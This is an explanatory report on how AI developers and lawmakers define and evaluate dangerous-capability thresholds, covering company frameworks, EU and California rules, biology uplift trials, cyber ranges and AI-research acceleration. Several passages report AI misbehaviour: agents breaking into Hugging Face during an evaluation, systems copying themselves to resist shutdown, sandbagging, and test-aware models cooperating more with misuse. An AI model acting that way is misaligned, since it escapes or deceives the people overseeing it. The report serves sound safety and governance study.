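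1. **Threat scenario:** Someone with a science degree but no weapons expertise wants to cause mass casualties.
2. **Capability:** This person is held back by a lack of know-how, which a good enough model could supply.
3. **Wording:** The threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
4. **Safeguards:** Anthropic filters dangerous requests and answers, vets the users it exempts from the filters, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft.

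A mistake in the first two steps affects the later steps. For example, if amateurs mainly fail because they can't handle live cultures or buy the ingredients, a model that only explains the theory will cross the threshold without adding much danger.

Each company also chooses which scenarios to include. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company now handles persuasion outside the framework. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September of that year.

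### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, call its two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons whose consequences could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the small number is in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023.

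OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table paraphrases all three companies' thresholds, using the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research |
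|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon. CB-2: replaces the rare specialist a well-resourced team would need for a novel one | None | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
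| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
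| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress accelerates substantially beyond historical rates, or a model could fully automate any Google team working on AI at comparable cost |

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) merged AI research with misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). It also added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, presumably to flag models before they reach a critical level.

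Some thresholds are worded relative to a baseline year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic similarly refers back to 2023 in CB-2. A fixed baseline is sensible because a company that compared each new model with last year's might find only a little extra help every time, even as the total help kept growing. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has this weakness because it changes as the best models improve.

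Google DeepMind's levels refer to expected harm, which makes them partly risk thresholds in Koessler and colleagues' sense. Two companies could therefore test the same model, agree on everything it can do, and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold, because one expected fewer people to misuse it.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so hacking skills like Astra's would not by themselves put a model over a threshold, though Anthropic can still restrict such a model. The policy does have a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage. This threshold depends partly on how a company uses a model, so the same model could cross it when helping to train its successor but not when answering customers' questions.

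None of the three companies uses AGI or superintelligence as a trigger. OpenAI mentions AGI when it states its mission. Its Critical level for AI research comes closest to such a category, because a superhuman AI researcher would meet it. Magic, a coding start-up in METR's comparison, named its document an "AGI Readiness Policy" but used a score on a programming benchmark as its trigger.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

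On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the then unreleased Astra. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company also consulted experts and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement.

"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because it lets a company act before anyone has shown that a model can break into many well-defended systems, which would be hard to show safely. Another reason for caution is weak elicitation, where tests fail to bring out everything a model can do. Bello notes that OpenAI calls its evaluations of Astra "a lower bound".

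OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a model at the High level is released. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what protection would be good enough. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

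On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The Critical level changed who could use which abilities and delayed some work for a few weeks, but it did not keep Astra off the market. It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company would probably have tightened its controls that month anyway.

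OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group, decides when the company has specified adequate protection, which also weakens the duty to halt. Outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI that Astra's refusals are hard to get around and that its controls on the full version are strict enough. The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. OpenAI wrote the text in April 2025, and in August 2026 Axios reported that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

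### Anthropic's rewording of its biological threshold

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 met the company's biological threshold "under a very literal reading" of the phrase "significantly help". In May the company changed CB-2 to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, drew a different conclusion, which Bello quotes: "A safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor."

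The new wording is better in some ways. Almost any competent chatbot helps an expert team a little, and "significantly" leaves readers to decide how much help is too much. A description that specifies the team, its budget, the missing specialist and the year of the comparison is more useful to testers. They could, for example, give recent PhDs a harmless design problem of similar difficulty and see whether the model makes up for the specialist they lack.

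But the new wording excludes some models that the old phrase would plausibly have covered. Suppose a model helps a weapons team finish in one year instead of three, but the team still needs its world-leading specialist. The model has given significant help without substituting for the specialist. Anthropic may be right that a shortage of such people is the main obstacle to a novel weapon. If it is wrong, the new threshold excludes models that it should cover.

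The timing of the change looks worse than its text. Anthropic rewrote the threshold about a month after a model met the wording, which could mean that it had found a flaw in the threshold or that it found the threshold inconvenient. Anthropic could have made it easier to tell which by keeping the old threshold for models it had already tested, or by asking an outside body to approve the replacement.

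The stakes were lower than the argument suggests, though. When a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats. Its more demanding measures for CB-2, such as safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass reliably, are recommendations for the whole industry.

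### A threshold that depends on the pace of research

Anthropic has had even more trouble with its AI research threshold. A model could cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research staff at up to five times their cost. The threshold could also be crossed through "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, rather than by any single model. The rate must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

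In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when developers achieve that in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

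The company has revised this threshold twice since introducing the current version of its policy in February 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to progress, not productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It said the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

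The pace of AI progress is no easier to measure than to define. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from 2, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

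On 10 November Anthropic told US financial regulators, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

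Acting on expectations is reasonable here because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has accelerated, the research behind the new models is already finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

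At this threshold Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and will publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but it does not have to stop development.

### The end of the unconditional pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version, in February 2026, removed that commitment.

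Anthropic gives a collective-action argument for the change. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It now promises to delay development as needed in two cases, both of which require a model that crosses the AI research threshold:

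- **Anthropic is ahead:** It has developed such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- **Competitors are careful:** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then at least match their protections.

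In the most likely case, which falls between these two, several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. A race seems most dangerous in this case, but a pause by one company would also do the least good. This argument against pausing is stronger for a company that has little effect on the overall pace than for a leader, whose pause would ease the pressure on everyone else.

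Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is true, but it also supports CeSIA's complaint. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of reasons to doubt the company, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay of its Mythos model.

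Anthropic has since voluntarily slowed down in some ways. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that he had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A voluntary delay protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but a company under pressure can end it without breaking a promise.

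### What the EU and California require companies to state

GovAI observes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators adopted the idea of a threshold but let the companies choose the level.

The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must define risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one.

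The requirement for an unreached tier is useful because it prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. But Bello objects that each company sets its own tiers. One company could set its top tier at helping a novice make a known pathogen and another at designing a new one, and both might comply.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside evaluators. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic had put CB-2 in a framework under this law, it could still have rewritten the threshold in May, but it would have had to publish its reasons.

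California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if it happens in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under that law while staying well below a threshold in its developer's policy.

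Anthropic deals with this mismatch by using "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense in its Responsible Scaling Policy and covering laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Calvin criticises the SB 53 framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If he is right, the document that a Californian court could enforce lacks Anthropic's best-known promises.

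Both systems mostly check whether a company keeps to what it has written:

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company |
| Who sees the evidence | The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model | The public sees the framework and summaries of risk assessments; the state's emergency office receives summaries about internal use |
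| Who can act | The AI Office, which has been able to evaluate models and fine providers since August 2026 | The Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |

The AI Office has more power than California's Attorney General to question a threshold itself, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not they follow the code. A tier set far too high would be poor evidence of compliance. In California, the Attorney General could more easily pursue a company for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about risk than for choosing a weak threshold.

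Anthropic sets its own thresholds, but it writes in its policy that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would include audits, evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits on self-improving AI.

### The Finland–Norway call

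Leaders and other signatories from 29 countries, among them Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, support a proposal known as the Finland–Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and so does the European Commission. According to Bello, the call proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

A meeting is a mild consequence, so the threshold could be fairly low. A false alarm would only lead the 29 countries to hold an unnecessary meeting, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill it could shut down a company. Bello objects that states can't respond together to a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that a company has crossed it.

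They could start from the dangers that company frameworks already share, such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but would have to choose one level for each. For cyberattacks, they could adopt OpenAI's High level, its Critical level or something in between, but Anthropic's policy has no comparable level.

They would also need to learn in time that a company had crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. Anthropic disclosed in a revised paragraph of a stock market filing that it had met its AI research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The Finland–Norway proposal would need to require companies to notify the new institution directly, and somebody would have to check the companies that reported nothing.

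## How evaluations decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed

Anyone who wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has to turn a sentence in a policy into an experiment. This takes four steps:

1. Choose tasks that stand in for the threat. Testers can't let anyone make a dangerous pathogen, so they pick a safer procedure that requires similar skills.
2. Elicit the model's best performance, with a good harness, enough computing time and no refusals.
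3. Find a baseline, such as how well people do without AI.
4. Decide whether the result meets the threshold's wording.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment at every step. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. A tester has to choose the procedure, the participants and how much time they get, then decide whether, for example, doubling the participants' success rate counts as significant help. Two careful testers could make different choices and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

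### Why absence is harder to show

A model that completes a task can do that task, unless it cheated or the answer was in its training data. Failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the task or had a poor harness or too little time.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. On one set of hacking tasks, the institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but was less reliable on the sixth. It solved the sixth on every attempt too when testers removed the limit, so the limit had caused the apparent weakness.

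A model can also fail an evaluation before it reaches the step that tests the dangerous capability. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A later version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

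Testers can sometimes make a good case that a model lacks a dangerous capability by finding a skill that the threat requires and the model doesn't have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model does not have CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. A missing skill is better evidence than a low average score because it can block a whole scenario, but a better harness or a knowledgeable partner might supply it.

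### Uplift: 153 novices in a laboratory

Written biology tests are a poor substitute for watching people work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn practical skills by themselves. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

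The participants worked alone over eight weeks, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to use. The study mainly tested whether they could complete three tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They used a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

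Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the top of that interval corresponds to about 17% with it. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect that many people would call significant help.

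The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so this result is also consistent with no benefit.

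Strong benchmark scores did not lead to success in the laboratory, partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors a novice couldn't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it.

#### What the trial can show about present models

The trial can't show that any model released in 2026 falls below a capability threshold. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people with more practice may get better answers from them.

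The results from the internet group should stay useful for longer. About one novice in 15 completed the core sequence without AI, which gives later researchers a better baseline than the forecasts Hong and colleagues had to use. The trial is also a good reason not to treat a high score on a virology test as proof of uplift.

Even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. A malicious novice would also have to get the materials and combine the steps.

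No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. A company that relied only on such trials would usually learn whether a model had crossed the threshold after releasing it.

### Cyber: a 32-step attack

Hacking is easier to test, because a simulated network can resemble a real one and testers can attack it repeatedly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that goes from initial access to a company's network to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

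Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results. A version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development then finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

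The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. OpenAI's Critical cyber level refers to many well-defended systems, so even ten successes out of ten would not have shown that a model met it.

### What ten attempts can establish

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%. The table gives the range of true rates that fit each result, using the standard exact method for a 95% interval.

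| Successes in 10 attempts | True success rate could be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The first row is the easiest to check. If a model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of failing ten times in a row is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

If the true success rate *p* is 31%, the chance of seeing ten failures in ten attempts is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. A tester who sees ten failures therefore can't exclude a success rate of 31%. With three tries at that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once about 67% of the time.

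To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester would need nearly 370 failures and no successes, or about 37 billion tokens for one task at 100 million tokens per attempt. A single genuine success shows that a model can sometimes do the task. If a threshold covers what a model "can" do without specifying how often it must succeed, it is therefore much easier to prove that the model has crossed the threshold than that it has not.

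The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, which makes AISI's claim of an improvement more convincing.

These intervals account only for chance variation between repeated attempts at the same network, not for differences between networks. Testers would learn more about how the model would do on other networks by trying ten new ones than by making ten more attempts at this one, but AISI had only two simulations of this kind.

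### AI research: a doubled pace

For its AI research threshold, Anthropic measures how fast its models improve, as well as what any one model can do. It scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares the rate of improvement before and after a certain date. If the index rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress would have accelerated by a factor of 1.9. Someone then has to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI.

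Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September 2026 that the model was far from replacing the company's research staff and that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to including models that Anthropic had not yet released. An estimate based only on released models leaves out the company's latest progress.

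Overall, METR judged that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

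An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether progress has doubled. Under METR's figures, Anthropic would have to act if the rule required action unless a doubling could be ruled out, but not if it required action only once a doubling had been shown. A threshold needs to specify which standard applies, because measurements are likely to be least decisive when a company is close to the threshold.

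The verdict can also depend on how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered this number very uncertain. If progress had become 2.2 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.96 times the old one. Anthropic's policy would probably treat the threshold as crossed, because progress would have doubled and AI would plausibly have caused much of the change. But the phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", read literally, would not cover this case, because AI alone would not have doubled the pace.

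METR's staff read the evidence differently. Most of the relevant researchers doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. After METR's report on October came out, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already, in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The later date may explain some of the difference. Seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

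### Two verdicts on self-replication

Several lists of dangerous capabilities include self-replication, because a model that can copy itself to other computers might be hard to shut down. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI systems could already replicate themselves. The team, from Fudan University in Shanghai, built the systems from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which were weaker than the leading models of the time. The paper also reported that the systems could use this ability to avoid shutdown and create chains of copies.

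The following year, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a broad set of recent models and concluded that none had crossed its red lines (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). Both teams may have reported their results accurately, because they asked slightly different questions and may have tested different models.

The Fudan researchers told each system to copy itself and judged whether it completed the whole job. In a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), they contrast this with earlier evaluations that divided self-replication into smaller tasks, in which models still failed some of the tasks. The two methods can give different results, because a model can fail a small task that it would have worked around in the full job, or pass every small task and then fail to combine them.

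Shanghai AI Laboratory divides the risk into the environment, the capability and the "threat source", meaning whatever makes a system depart from its intended purpose. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later edition, describes a test in which an outside process keeps shutting down copies of the service that an agent runs on. The agent scores points for recognising the situation, intending to resist, and creating a new copy.

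Suppose a model copies itself nine times out of ten when asked to, but never when it is merely under threat. It would cross a threshold based on the Fudan test but not one based on the laboratory's later test. For a capability threshold, the direct request seems the better test, because a malicious user could make the same request. The later test is more informative about whether a model might escape without anyone wanting it to. The lab's 2026 edition describes an agent that completed all three stages, so its later findings are less reassuring.

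The test environment matters at least as much as the instruction. A "self-replication red line" could refer to a model copying files on a computer it already controls, or to the far harder task of stealing its own weights from a guarded server and finding other machines to run them.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need a model to behave in tests as it would in real use, but models can increasingly tell the two apart. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in that model linked to recognising tests. The model then behaved modestly worse in certain ways, particularly by cooperating more with harmful instructions and misuse.

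That experiment concerned how the model chose to behave. For capability thresholds, the greater worry is that a model will recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The possibility of sandbagging makes a failure even harder to interpret, but a genuine success still shows that the model has the ability.

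### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Testers can allow for uncertain results by setting the warning threshold well below the dangerous level, so that a moderate error doesn't change the conclusion. METR used such a safety margin with OpenAI's models in 2025. After testing GPT-5, it judged that neither GPT-5 nor further incremental development of similar models was likely to pose certain serious risks. It later estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and could judge the model low-risk despite that uncertainty.

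The margin between a model's estimated capability and a threshold gets smaller as models improve. Anthropic had little margin left by October 2026, when METR's best estimate was 1.9 and the threshold was 2.

Companies also save time by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 to be very low partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This is sensible for one comparison, but small differences add up. If each of five successive models is 10% better than the one before, the last is about 61% better than the model the company originally tested, so at some point the company has to repeat the full assessment.

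Under precautionary designation, a company applies the safeguards for a threshold without first proving that the model has crossed it. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI acted on Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, which makes sense when tests can't easily show that a model lacks a capability. It also raises the risk of false positives, which can affect ordinary users. For example, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) for Opus 5.5 while it worked on filters that were blocking too many harmless requests.

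#### What outside testers can add

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a convenient answer, but may lack the time or access needed to judge the model correctly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks in its capability testing. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

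Anthropic wrote in the system card that external testing was consistent with its finding on the AI research threshold, but METR stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card might think METR had confirmed more than it had.

Better access to a model makes the test stronger. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. Such access helps testers draw out the model's full abilities and notice cheating. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

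Outsiders may also be unable to check the version that customers will use. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI had no obligation to act on AISI's findings.

METR had much deeper access for its autumn review of Anthropic, but the company's redactions limited what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would help other developers speed up and so increase the risks that worried METR.

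That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect it. A second evaluator with the same access could also examine the data and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would be worthwhile for a result as close to the threshold as 1.9.

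## The case for and against categories, tested on hard examples

Evaluators test for known dangers, such as help with pathogens, hacking or automated AI research. People who want a threshold at AGI or superintelligence worry more about dangers that nobody has identified yet. Their critics answer that nobody could tell when a system had crossed such a threshold.

### The argument for a category threshold

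Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre both care more about an AI system's overall power than about any one skill. Neither sets out his case in numbered steps, but together their arguments come to roughly this:

1. A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the threats that its authors have named.
2. A sufficiently general and autonomous system can acquire dangerous capabilities that aren't on the list.
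3. Testing may reveal those capabilities too late.
4. A safety rule therefore needs a threshold based on generality or superintelligence.

Miotti argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that export controls and pre-release tests fall far short, because AI companies are trying to build fully autonomous systems that could overpower a country's security institutions. He considers such systems much worse than a cyberweapon.

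Any list of thresholds covers only the dangers people thought of when they wrote it, but they can add more later. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its thresholds in 2025, and a regulator could add a newly discovered danger in the same way. This works only if somebody notices the danger while it is still small.

A system that met Aguirre's definition of full AGI would almost automatically have dangerous abilities that a list of capability thresholds leaves out, because it could do roughly any intellectual task an expert can do and could learn new ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a crime syndicate using such a system to hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once. A list would be even less useful against superintelligence, which he considers unpredictable by definition.

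The claim is weaker for current models, which are general but still have gaps, but it doesn't depend on the more dramatic predictions about AI. According to a reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, self-improvement can't accelerate forever and AI systems won't spontaneously develop their own goals. Even if both are true, a person could still direct a very general system to learn something dangerous.

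Testing has already come too late at least once, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. But a threshold at superintelligence would take effect later than most alternatives. A regulator who waits for a system to become superintelligent will act later than one who responds to its first successful cyberattack. The risk of discovering a danger too late is a reason to set a threshold early, whatever it measures.

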